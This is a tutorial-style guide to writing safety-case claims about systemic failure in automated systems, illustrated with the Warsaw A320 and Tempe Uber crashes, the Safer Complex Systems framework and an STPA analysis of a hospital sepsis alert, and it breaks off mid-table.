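# Writing safety-case claims about the causes of systemic failure in automated systems with learned components

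## What a systemic failure is, and what a safety case must say about it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers of self-driving vehicles now write them too. Much of the argument usually concerns parts that may break. But automated systems can also do harm while every part works as its designers specified. Safety engineers call this systemic failure, and it results from how the parts, people, organisations and surroundings interact.

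*Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) suggests two ways for a safety case to deal with systemic failure. The writer can keep complexity in mind throughout the existing claims, or can add "specific claims and targeted evidence" about the causes of systemic failures. The advantage of a specific claim is that someone can check it and find it false. However, the paper makes the suggestion in a single sentence and gives no procedure for carrying it out.

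### A safety case in miniature

An invented example is a driverless shuttle that carries visitors around a hospital campus. Its safety case would contain hundreds of claims, but five pieces are enough to show how a safety case works. Engineers usually draw the pieces as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which gives each kind of piece its own shape.

| Piece | In the shuttle's safety case | Shape |
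|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry visitors on the campus loop in daylight. | Rectangle |
| Argument step | The top claim holds if the shuttle controls every hazard on the hazard list. | Parallelogram |
| Sub-claim | The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps into its path. | Rectangle |
| Evidence | Records of 400 test-track runs with a moving dummy. | Circle |
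| Assumption | The campus road gives at least as much grip as the test track. | Oval marked "A" |

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and either evidence or further claims must support it. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A small one might be "the campus loop in daylight".

Now suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the emergency entrance. The shuttle stops, as it should. More people wander across, so it keeps waiting, and an ambulance comes up behind it and cannot get past. The top claim is false, even though the sub-claim is true, the test records are sound and the road grips well. The weak point is the argument step, because the people who drew up the hazard list included what the shuttle might hit but left out what it might block.

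### Component failure and systemic failure

A component failure occurs when a part stops doing what its specification requires. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses a formal definition from an international vocabulary standard, under which a failure ends a system's ability to perform a required function or leaves it unable to perform within specified limits.

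*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an aircraft tyre that bursts on landing because a badly made brake has seized and the wheel cannot turn. It does not class this failure as systemic, because one can identify the faulty part and a sound one would have prevented the burst.

The crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 is harder to blame on a faulty part. The Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway after landing and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, nevertheless lists the aircraft as serviceable.

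An A320 slows down on the ground with spoilers (panels that destroy the wing's lift), thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Reversers or spoilers that deploy fully in flight are dangerous, so the designers locked both out until sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers unlocked either under that condition or when wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes had a separate wheel-speed condition. The crew could not override the lockout on the spoilers and reversers.

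A storm front was crossing the airport that afternoon. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against the crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway at about 151 knots, compared with the roughly 130 expected in the report. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight, and the left landing-gear leg did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The conditions formed a loop, because the lift that the spoilers were meant to remove was keeping them shut. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

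AVIATE (2024) teaches system safety with a shorter account, in which hydroplaning and other factors misled the software and the pilots could not activate the reversers. According to the accident report's more exact timeline, the reversers did work, but late, and the hydroplaning occurred during the rollout, when it weakened the braking.

Other factors may have contributed to the Warsaw accident. Three of the four main tyres had worn treads, which may have helped the aircraft to slide, though new tyres would not have removed the nine-second delay. The report also criticises the crew, whose display showed more tailwind than the manual allowed and who tried to brake when they should have gone around for another attempt. Someone could fairly call the accident pilot error, but Lufthansa's manual allowed the extra 20 knots in windshear if the runway was long enough, and its landing-distance tables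 gave no method for calculating how much more runway the extra speed would require.

The AVIATE slides contain a cleaner example. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and in a planned test one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software instead fired a live missile from a better position, as its designers had intended. Nobody involved knew that it could make the substitution.

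A rough way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replaying each one with every part meeting its specification exactly. The tyre would not burst, but at Warsaw the left leg would still compress nine seconds late, and the Navy jet would still fire the live missile. The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, calls the first kind a component failure accident and the other two component interaction accidents. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even when no component has failed.

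Engineers also use the term "systematic failure", which is easily confused with "systemic failure". Khlaaf explains that software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and not from random wear. An ordinary programming bug is systematic but not systemic, because the program departs from its specification and correcting the program is enough to fix it.

Faulty components can still play a part in systemic failure. In September 2008 a tyre exploded under a Learjet 60 during take-off at Columbia, South Carolina. Thomas (2019) describes how the explosion damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the computer registered the aircraft as being in flight, rejected the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased thrust instead. The aircraft was wrecked even though the control system operated as designed. The replacement test would classify this as a component failure, since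 a sound tyre would have prevented the crash, and that is a weakness of the test. Burton and colleagues give a better account, in which faulty components, software bugs and wear can contribute to a systemic failure without being sufficient for it. The tyre burst led to unwanted thrust only because of how the control logic responded to the damaged sensors. A safety case that answers the Learjet accident only with a claim about tyre quality does not address that logic, which could respond the same way if the sensors were damaged again.

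### Emergence, and whether anyone can write a claim about it

The definitions behind the word "systemic" come from complexity science. An emergent behaviour belongs to the whole system and comes from the way its parts interact, such as a traffic jam that forms on a motorway for no visible reason. Burton and colleagues call a system complex if some of its behaviours are emergent and cannot be predicted from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) keeps that definition almost unchanged. It defines a systemic failure as a system-level failure that comes from interactions between the behaviours of the components, and from interactions with the environment or dependence on it. The definition also covers people and institutions. For example, a driver and an automated car may act on inconsistent models of the road, or a regulator may allow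 a deployment that it should have refused.

McDermid and colleagues point out that a system with few parts can be complex. They expect small systems that use machine learning to be complex, especially if the learning continues in service.

Taken literally, the definition means that nobody can predict an emergent behaviour from the parts and their interactions, so nobody can write a safety-case claim about its cause in advance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder sense, in which a property is emergent when its description is simple at the level of the whole system but needlessly complicated at the level of components. It treats safety as one such property. This sense fits the accidents better. An analyst who had considered the A320's lockout conditions together with the practice of landing fast and banked in a crosswind could have foreseen a delay, though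 perhaps not its length. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. They see the unsafe behaviour as emerging from the aircraft and its pilots together, and say that a simulation with pilots in it might have exposed the problem.

Many systemic causes can be found before an accident, and each of these can have its own claim in the safety case. Some will stay hidden, and the safety case must address those too.

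### Foreseen and unforeseen events

In ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without a fault, a triggering condition is a scenario or input that reveals a weakness in the system. Difficult lighting for a camera is one example. Engineers can design around the triggering conditions they know, or keep the vehicle out of them. Burton and McDermid think some unknown ones will always remain in a complex system, because they are combinations of outside circumstances and internal states that are very hard to predict. If we apply the term to aviation, the triggering condition at Warsaw was a fast, banked touchdown on one leg.

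Robustness is the ability to cope with foreseen events. The A320's lockout was a robustness measure, since its designers had foreseen a reverser opening in flight and had guarded against it. Resilience is the ability to stay safe in events that nobody foresaw. The design was less resilient because the crew could not override the lockout. But an override would have added a risk, since a crew that can override the lockout on the runway can also do so by mistake in the air.

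The published definitions of resilience are slightly inconsistent. Burton and colleagues first describe it as absorbing the unforeseeable and remaining unchanged, but then allow the system to change its behaviour, or even its purpose, as long as it continues to operate safely. McDermid and colleagues deliberately include systems that stay safe by reducing their capability. A safety case needs the looser definition. A shuttle that abandons its route and parks has changed its behaviour completely, but what matters is whether it is safe where it parks, and it may not be if it parks outside an emergency entrance.

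Robustness and resilience claims need different wording. A robustness claim can specify the event, as in "the shuttle stops for a pedestrian." Resilience by definition concerns events nobody has thought of yet, so a resilience claim has to specify a capability instead, such as "a remote operator can move the shuttle within 60 seconds, whatever made it stop." Testers can check that capability without knowing which unforeseen events will occur.

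### Three kinds of uncertainty

Burton and McDermid sort the doubts about such a system by where they enter.

Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether anyone has fully stated what safe behaviour is in every situation that could reasonably be anticipated in the operational design domain. For example, the hospital, the shuttle company and the ambulance service may each have a different answer, or none, to how long the shuttle may block a doorway. A related idea is the semantic gap, which is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The A320's designers presumably intended the reversers to work only on the ground, but specified that they work only with both legs compressed. At Warsaw, the aircraft was on the ground for nine seconds before both legs were compressed.

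Technical uncertainty is about how predictably the parts perform. Sensors degrade in bad weather, and a system may react differently to two similar-looking inputs. Assurance uncertainty is about whether the safety argument is complete, whether the evidence supports it, and whether it will still hold after the system, its surroundings or public expectations change. For example, the shuttle's 400 runs with a dummy may show very little about how it handles wheelchairs.

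The three kinds of uncertainty affect one another. Imprecise measurement of a part weakens the evidence, and a vague specification undermines the top claim, however good the evidence supporting it. But each kind takes different work to reduce. Another thousand runs on the test track would reduce the technical uncertainty about the shuttle's braking but would not help answer the question about the doorway. Before collecting evidence for a claim about a systemic cause, it helps to identify which kind of uncertainty the claim is meant to reduce.

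### What a learned component changes

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The shuttle's pedestrian detector would be one, because engineers collect labelled images and fit a model to them rather than writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

This removes the standard for judging whether a component has failed. Engineers may set a target, such as finding 99.9% of the pedestrians in a test set, but an average target does not specify what the detector should do in each scene. If the detector misses a man in a dark coat and still meets its target, it is hard to say whether it has failed or worked as built. The replacement test does not help, because there is no detailed specification to build the replacement to, and a fresh copy of the same model will miss the same man. Engineers have data in place of a specification, so Burton and McDermid emphasise the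 model of the operational design domain, which engineers use to judge whether the training and test data are complete.

The errors of a learned component also tend to cluster in particular situations, which an overall error rate does not show. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 across the whole test set. If the misses are spread evenly, the miss rate is the same everywhere. If they all occur in scenes with a low sun, and such scenes make up 2% of the examples, the detector misses one pedestrian in 20 in those scenes. Khlaaf objects on related grounds to borrowing hardware methods for AI systems, because those methods assume that failures are random. Kroll and colleagues add that a benchmark score is a property of a component, and that good scores are necessary but do not establish safety on their own.

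Replacing a worn brake restores the old behaviour, but retraining the detector to cope with a low sun produces new behaviour, which may also differ at noon, in scenes the old version handled correctly. Test results, and any claims that rest on them, therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Retraining can also cause problems in parts of the system that nobody changed. Suppose the engineers had tuned the shuttle's braking to a detector that reported pedestrians late and with high confidence. A retrained detector that reports them earlier and with lower confidence may do better on every test, but the shuttle will brake more often, including outside the emergency entrance.

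## Draw the system boundary and list candidate causes

Anyone looking for systemic causes first has to decide what counts as the system. "The shuttle" could mean one vehicle with its sensors, computer and brakes. It could also mean all the hospital's shuttles and their control room, or the whole campus road network, including pedestrians, ambulances and the people who set the traffic rules. Engineers call the part they choose the system of interest and treat the rest as its environment.

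The system boundary has no natural position. McDermid and colleagues describe drawing it as an explicit decision, and warn that the decision will reflect the biases of the people who make it. They add that the results of a safety analysis hold only for the boundary the analysts chose.

### How a narrow boundary hides a cause

Suppose the hospital runs six shuttles and has one remote operator for all of them. The safety case claims that the operator can move a stopped shuttle within 60 seconds. Testers stop one shuttle 50 times, and the operator moves it within the limit each time. The claim looks sound if the system is defined as a single shuttle.

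Then a fire alarm goes off in the main building. Hundreds of people walk out onto the loop and all six shuttles stop. The operator can move only one at a time, so the last shuttle may wait six minutes. An analyst who had included the control room in the system could have found this problem by counting the operators. An analyst who had included the road network could have found a worse one, because the same alarm calls out a fire engine and the stopped shuttles block the road it needs. A blackout in San Francisco caused similar trouble for a robotaxi fleet.

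No signal passes between the shuttles and the fire engine, so a wiring diagram wouldn't show this problem. *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems* (McDermid, Garnett and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interconnectivity, where parts exchange signals or have a physical link, from interdependency, where one part's behaviour depends on another's without any connection. It adds that safety is harder to ensure in ad hoc systems, which arise when independently conceived systems start to interact in ways that nobody planned. The shuttle service and the hospital's fire plan form an ad hoc system.

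Each extension of the system boundary brings in more people and equipment that the shuttle company cannot control or test, and the analysis may never end. Burton and colleagues recommend choosing an initial scope and revising it whenever something outside it turns out to matter. Their own scope for automated driving was wide from the start and included roads, other road users, emergency services, regulations and the responsible authorities.

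A reasonable rule is to include anything that changes what the shuttle has to do, or whose work the shuttle can disrupt. The fire engine meets both conditions. Anything left outside the boundary should be written down as an assumption, such as "no two shuttles need the operator at the same time", so that somebody can later notice if it is false.

A concept of operations, a document describing how an organisation intends to use its staff and technology, is a good place to look for things to include. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, urges organisations that test automated vehicles to use one because it can expose hazards where staff, organisations and machines meet.

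### The Safer Complex Systems framework

After drawing a provisional boundary, the analyst needs a way to search inside it. Burton, McDermid and their co-authors developed the six-element Safer Complex Systems framework from case studies in aviation, road transport, health care and supply networks.

| Element | Meaning | In the fire-alarm example |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | Features that make the system hard to predict or manage | Shuttles, pedestrians and fire engines share a road, and nobody manages all of them |
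| Consequences of complexity | Effects of those features that can become unsafe if nobody manages them | Calls to the operator jump from none to six at once |
| Systemic failures | Failures of the whole system that affect safety | The fire engine cannot reach the building |
| Design-time controls | Measures that engineers and managers take before the system enters service | A route that keeps clear of the fire lane |
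| Operation-time controls | Measures that staff take while the system runs | Evacuation drills that include the control room |
| Exacerbating factors | Conditions that make complexity worse or weaken the controls | The company has cut the control room to one operator |

The first three elements form a line from causes through consequences to systemic failures. The paper models this line on ordinary safety engineering, in which a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, which leads to a failure. It cautions that the relationships in a complex system are less simple than the line suggests.

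In the framework, "cause" means a cause of complexity, but the writer of a safety case wants causes of harm. A cut in control-room staff counts as an exacerbating factor in the framework, for example, but it could easily be a systemic cause of harm that deserves its own claim. The list of candidates should therefore draw on the framework's causes, consequences and exacerbating factors.

The framework also has three layers. The task and technical layer contains the equipment and the work of the people around it, including bystanders who may not know that they are part of the system. The management layer covers how companies coordinate design, operation and maintenance. The governance layer covers laws, standards and regulators. Problems in one layer often cause problems in another. For example, if no regulator sets a minimum number of remote operators, a company may cut control room staff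 to save money, and shuttles then have to queue for an operator. An engineer who looked only at the technical layer would miss the cause of the queue.

### Guide words for finding causes

A guide word is a short prompt that a group of experts works through together. Engineers already use guide words in hazard and operability studies to look for ways a system could depart from its design. McDermid and colleagues provide 15 guide words for causes of complexity. The table rephrases their definitions as questions a group could ask about the shuttle.

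| Layer | Guide word | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Multiple jurisdictions | Do different laws or authorities apply to different parts of the route? |
| Governance | Diversity of needs and risk perception | Who bears more of the risk than others, and would they accept it? |
| Governance | Rapid technological change | Which parts of the shuttle do current standards not yet cover? |
| Governance | Weak science basis | What does the design rely on that nobody knows how to predict? |
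| Management | No single owner | Who owns the road, the shuttles and the control room, and who settles disagreements? |
| Management | Supply chains and cross-domain collaboration | Which suppliers work to another industry's standards? |
| Management | Diversity of stakeholders in design and operation | Whom does the shuttle affect that nobody has consulted? |
| Management | Path dependency | Which design choices survive from an older vehicle or site? |
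| Task and technical | Heterogeneity of components | Where do different types or versions of equipment have to work together? |
| Task and technical | Interconnectivity and interdependency | What else stops or changes when a shuttle stops? |
| Task and technical | Memory | Can stored data from an earlier trip affect this one? |
| Task and technical | Environmental complexity and open boundaries | What might appear on the loop that was not there last year? |
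| Task and technical | Human–system interaction | What must a person notice or decide, and how fast? |
| Task and technical | Evolution, adaptation and self-organisation | How will people behave once they are used to the shuttle? |
| Task and technical | Collaborating systems without a common manager | Where does the shuttle rely on others to make room? |

Some guide words are easy to confuse, such as path dependency and memory. Path dependency concerns how a design came about, while memory concerns how the system behaves. McDermid and colleagues found both in the failure of a British air traffic control system in December 2014. The system showed path dependency because it still contained old software, and memory because it stored its inputs and replayed them to the backup, which then failed in exactly the same way.

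Their example of environmental complexity is Volvo's first tests of automated driving in Australia, in 2017. Engineers had trained the system to predict the paths of animals such as deer and elk, but it could not cope with kangaroos.

The group should write down each answer as a full sentence that a tester can check, such as "several shuttles may need the operator at the same moment." A phrase like "human–system interaction" is too vague to support or refute. Who is in the group also matters, because the shuttle's engineers may know little about how ambulance crews approach the emergency entrance, which a crew member could explain in a minute.

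A second pass can use the consequences and exacerbating factors, two of which are especially useful for the shuttle. Risk transference means that a risk moves from one party to another, perhaps without either noticing, as when a company relies on pedestrians to keep out of the way. Long-tail dependencies are links between things that seem unrelated in normal conditions but go wrong together in extreme ones. For example, the demand for the operator and the demand for a clear road seemed unrelated until the fire alarm.

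### Model, authority and decision mismatch

The group can also work backwards from the framework's list of systemic failures. At the governance layer these are inappropriate deployment decisions and inadequate regulatory control. At the management layer they are unanticipated risks, an unfair distribution of risk, and a legal situation in which nobody responsible for the system can be held to account. The task and technical layer has three kinds of mismatch, all of which could occur when the shuttle blocks the ambulance.

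- **Model mismatch:** the system's picture of the world differs from the picture that its operators, its designers or other systems have. The ambulance driver expects the shuttle to pull over, but the shuttle's software does not represent ambulances at all.
- **Authority mismatch:** a person is responsible for an action but the design does not let them carry it out. A security guard has to keep the entrance clear but has no means of moving the shuttle. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX pilots, who had limited authority over the aircraft's automatic controls.
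- **Decision mismatch:** a decision is reasonable given the available data but unsafe given the wider situation. Waiting for pedestrians is sensible unless an ambulance is behind.

McDermid and colleagues suggest dividing model mismatch further. The model may leave out something it needs, lag too far behind events, or conflict with the model another system or operator is using. Adding ambulances to the shuttle software's model would correct an omission but not help if the software recognised them ten seconds too late.

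Every system has some mismatch, because its sensors are incomplete and take time to respond. The paper counts only mismatches large enough to affect safety. It gives no threshold, so the group has to decide what is large enough for its own system.

### The death in Tempe

Burton and colleagues illustrate the framework with a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An experimental system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

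The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movement and predicted a new path based on the new class. It tracked her until the crash but, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported, never predicted that she would cross the car's lane.

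The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid a collision. Its designers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to suppress braking in this situation and leave the response to the operator. They had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving, so that the two systems would not conflict. The operator was looking down towards her phone. According to the NTSB summary that Appicharla quotes, she looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

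Suppressing the brakes made sense only if the operator was watching the road, so Uber needed good reason to believe she would be. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to a single operator per car less than five months earlier, and that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB found that Uber supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate way to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and traced all three failings to poor safety culture.

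At the governance layer, the NTSB found that Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing sufficiently. McDermid and colleagues add that the state wanted to promote automated driving, which they think, with hindsight, conflicted with safety. The NTSB also made a recommendation to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, about the companies that test such vehicles (NHTSA, 2020). The system boundary could therefore include NHTSA as another possible contributor.

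Burton and colleagues conclude that the software's weaknesses and the operator's inattention were both emergent and arose at least partly from the management and governance layers. The official findings broadly support this conclusion but differ in emphasis. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed the failings of Uber and Arizona as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's impairment and her decision to cross away from a crosswalk. McDermid and colleagues discuss these two factors but reply that the car could not have determined why she was crossing and still needed to avoid her.

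A few details of their analysis are less reliable. They list an ambiguous strip of ground between the carriageways, which seemed to contain walkways, among the accident report's contributing factors. Their diagram shows an incentive scheme that rewarded operators for not intervening. Neither appears in the formal statement of causes that Appicharla quotes. They also contradict themselves about whether Uber had a case to answer under Arizona law, which matters because they use Tempe to illustrate a failure of accountability.

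Better software would not have solved the problem of relying on an operator whose attention nobody checked. Fortune reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Even if that is right, the next object that the software misclassified would have exposed the problem again. A candidate cause for the safety case might therefore be "the braking design depends on an attentive operator, and the company does not know how attentive its operators are". Burton and colleagues suggest validating assumptions about the safety driver's performance and about how often pedestrians cross particular types of road.

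Tempe is weak evidence that the framework can find causes in advance, because the six elements were filled in after the accident report was available. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate what they would have foreseen, and Appicharla lists this hindsight bias among the limitations of accident studies. A better test is to apply the framework before anything has gone wrong.

### The red X on the motorway

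Burton and colleagues attempted this with Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which the UK was preparing to allow on its motorways. These systems drive the car under set conditions while the driver does something else, but the driver must be available to take over when those conditions end.

On some British motorways, called "smart motorways", electronic signs change the speed limit and open or close lanes. A red X above a lane means that vehicles must not travel in it and should move to another. In 2021, the regulations for lane-keeping systems did not address the red X or require the car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with those regulations and still continue along a closed lane towards a broken-down vehicle or a road worker.

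The guide word here is "multiple jurisdictions", because one set of rules covers the road and another covers the car. A manufacturer that drew the system boundary around the car and tested the car against the lane-keeping regulations would find nothing wrong. The paper also predicts a dispute over who is liable for a crash.

Two other guide words, "heterogeneity" and "interconnectivity", extend the problem to a motorway with cars from several manufacturers, each of which may handle the sign differently. The paper also raises the question of what human drivers will do when they see an automated car continue past a red X. If some follow it, the closed lane will contain more traffic than anyone would predict from the automated cars alone.

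A car approaching a closed lane must recognise the sign, or receive a message about it, before it can hand control back to the driver. The driver then needs enough time to stop reading or watching a film and change lanes. Both requirements remain even if, as a defender of the regulations could argue, a closed lane is outside the operational design domain and the car should therefore hand over.

The paper's proposed design-time control is to revise the specification so that lane-keeping cars can deal with smart motorways and different manufacturers' cars behave consistently, which may also require changes in regulation. Its operation-time control is to let the road direct the cars, for example by moving them all to the same side of a closed lane, or by moving them apart to open a path for an ambulance.

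However, connecting the cars to the road creates a new route for cyberattacks, and a single weakness could affect many cars at once. The paper therefore calls for repeating the analysis after such a change. The group should apply the guide words again to each proposed control, since a control can introduce new causes.

This example is more persuasive than Tempe because the paper identifies a specific gap from documents, without relying on an accident. The paper does not estimate how often a car would meet a red X or how likely a crash would be, so the gap remains a candidate cause. The rules may also have changed since 2021.

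### What the authors leave unfinished

McDermid and colleagues call their framework an initial version. They think it is ready for describing systems and accidents, but not yet for predicting risk. They are least sure of its categories of systemic failure. They believe nobody had tried to classify these failures before, and they expect later work to revise the categories.

The diagrams put causes, consequences and failures next to one another, but they also do not specify which cause leads to which failure or which control would prevent it. Someone who finds "no single owner" on the campus still has to explain how that could injure a patient. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to trace the path from cause to injury.

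The categories also overlap. "Accountability mismatch" appears both as a consequence of complexity and as a systemic failure. This is not a serious problem when compiling a list, since a cause can go under either category as long as it is recorded. But an empty category is not evidence that the system has no causes of that kind.

There is still little evidence that the framework works. In September 2020, 131 people from 20 countries tried it in two online workshops and broadly found it helpful. This suggests people can understand and use it, but a proper test would compare the causes found by groups with and without the guide words.

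### Ranking the list and recording what was dropped

Fifteen guide words and three possible boundaries can easily produce a hundred candidate causes. Many will describe the same problem in different words, so the group should merge those first.

Risk normally combines the severity of harm with its likelihood. McDermid and colleagues give a typical severity scale: catastrophic means several deaths or serious injuries, critical means one death or a few serious injuries, major means one serious injury or a few minor ones, and minor means a single minor injury. Likelihood is harder to estimate, because a company may have good figures for how often a brake fails but none for how often a fire alarm will stop six shuttles at once. Guessing could put an important cause at the bottom of the list.

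One way around this is to rank causes by severity first, then by how well existing controls deal with them. Likelihood can separate the remaining candidates where real data exist. A cause should move up the list if it disables several controls at once or if nobody understands it well enough to assess. The shuttle's list might begin like this.

| Candidate cause | Worst credible harm | Existing control | Decision |
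|---|---|---|---|
| A fire alarm stops every shuttle and also calls out a fire engine | Catastrophic | One remote operator | Keep, and analyse first |
| The hospital and the shuttle company each expect the other to clear the emergency entrance | Critical | None | Keep |
| Visitors step in front of shuttles because they have learned that shuttles always stop | Critical | Automatic braking | Keep, and collect data on near misses |
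| Campus and city authorities apply different traffic rules | Critical | The route stays on campus | Drop, but reconsider if the route changes |

The group should record why it dropped a cause, who agreed, and what would make them reconsider. McDermid and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for important design decisions because many faults come from changes that people did not fully understand. A dropped cause may likewise be harmless only because of a condition that somebody later changes.

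Smart motorways illustrate the danger. The original safety case drew on a trial in which drivers could use the hard shoulder at a reduced speed limit, with an emergency refuge every 500 metres. Injury accidents on the trial stretch fell by half. During the wider roll-out, the authorities allowed refuges 1.6 kilometres apart and the normal 70 mph limit, and did not install stopped-vehicle detection consistently. McDermid and colleagues report a significant increase in accidents on those stretches, though they had too little information to be sure of all the reasons. An entry such as "vehicle stranded in a live lane: low priority while refuges are 500 metres apart" would have given planners a reason to reconsider that priority before they changed the spacing.

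## Trace how each cause leads to harm

The shuttle's list of candidate causes includes "the hospital and the shuttle company each expect the other to clear the emergency entrance." That entry is not yet usable in a safety case, because organisations often misunderstand each other without anyone getting hurt. The author needs to add the steps between the misunderstanding and the harm: nobody clears the entrance, an ambulance waits, and its patient reaches treatment too late. A tester can check each step, and stopping any one of them prevents the harm.

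The path from cause to harm is harder to trace when it depends on people's habits. Suppose the same hospital installs an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. A patient with sepsis needs antibiotics quickly. A model trained on past patients' records estimates each patient's risk from data such as temperature, heart rate and blood tests. If the estimate passes a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen. A group working through the guide words might list "the model sends more alerts than nurses can look into" as a candidate cause. The group would still need to explain how that could injure someone.

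### What fault trees and failure-mode tables miss

Engineers have long used two tools to trace how causes lead to harm. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that starts from the system's parts and lists how each could fail and what effect that would have. One row might read "bedside monitor; reports too low a heart rate; model underestimates the risk". A fault tree starts from the harm and works down through AND and OR gates to the events that could produce it.

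The tree can also be used to calculate how often the alert fails to bring a doctor. The alert fails if the model misses the patient or the nurse dismisses the alert. If the model misses 20% of patients with sepsis and nurses dismiss 5% of the true alerts, the alert fails for 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%, of those patients.

Both tools work well for parts that break. Fault trees are good at exposing backups that share a weakness, and an FMEA helps a manufacturer make a component reliable. In a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meeting transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) complains that an FMEA covers many failures that don't affect safety. He guesses that starting the analysis from the harm could cut a 1,000-page table to 100 pages.

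A system can cause harm even when none of its components fails. Leveson describes car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and nobody could drive off until tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the car would list the ways the device could fail, but it would miss this problem because the device worked as designed.

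Leveson explains that analysing parts separately is sound only if they operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and are not in feedback loops. The 24% figure relies on these conditions because it was calculated with the 5% as a fixed property of nurses. But the share of alerts they dismiss may depend on how many false ones the model sends them.

A fault tree could include the box "nurse dismisses a true alert because most alerts are false", but only if the analyst thinks of it. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, told the NRC committee that a fault tree provides the gates but little guidance about what to put in the boxes.

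### Four steps on the sepsis alert

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a response to this problem. Leveson had concluded that the older techniques rested on assumptions from simpler, mostly analogue machines. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so the analyst looks for ways people and machines could give the wrong instruction, or the right one at the wrong time.

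The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people involved want to avoid, such as a patient dying of sepsis. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The hospital might choose three:

- H1: a patient with sepsis goes untreated for longer than the hospital's time limit.
- H2: a patient without sepsis receives strong antibiotics.
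- H3: staff are away from a patient who urgently needs them.

"The model misses a case" is not listed as a hazard, because a nurse may still notice the patient. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "every patient with sepsis receives treatment within the time limit".

Next the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions and what information comes back.

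| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | Sends an alert to the nurse | Patient data in the electronic record |
| Nurse | Calls the doctor, or dismisses the alert | Alerts, the record, and how the patient looks |
| Doctor | Orders tests and antibiotics | The nurse's call and the record |
| Hospital's alert committee | Sets the model's threshold | A monthly report of the share of sepsis cases flagged |

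The patient is the process they are all trying to control, and the record carries much of the feedback. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a spacecraft to illustrate how a wrong belief causes a loss. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded and set off the touchdown signal, so the computer registered the craft as landed and switched off the thrusters in mid-air. Leveson identifies the craft as the Mars Polar Lander, which was 40 metres up at the time.

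The nurse has beliefs about the patient and about the alert, including how often the alert is right. As the table above shows, no feedback reaches the nurse if they dismiss an alert and the patient develops sepsis on the next shift.

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. The analyst considers four ways each control action could lead to a hazard.

| Way of being unsafe | Model sends an alert | Nurse calls the doctor |
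|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No alert appears for a patient with sepsis (H1) | No call when an alert has appeared and the patient has sepsis (H1) |
| Provided | An alert about a healthy patient draws the nurse away from one in danger (H3) | The call draws the doctor away from a sicker patient (H3) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The alert appears after organs have begun to fail (H1) | The nurse finishes a two-hour round before calling (H1) |
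| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert disappears before the nurse reads it (H1) | The call ends before the doctor knows which patient it concerns (H1) |

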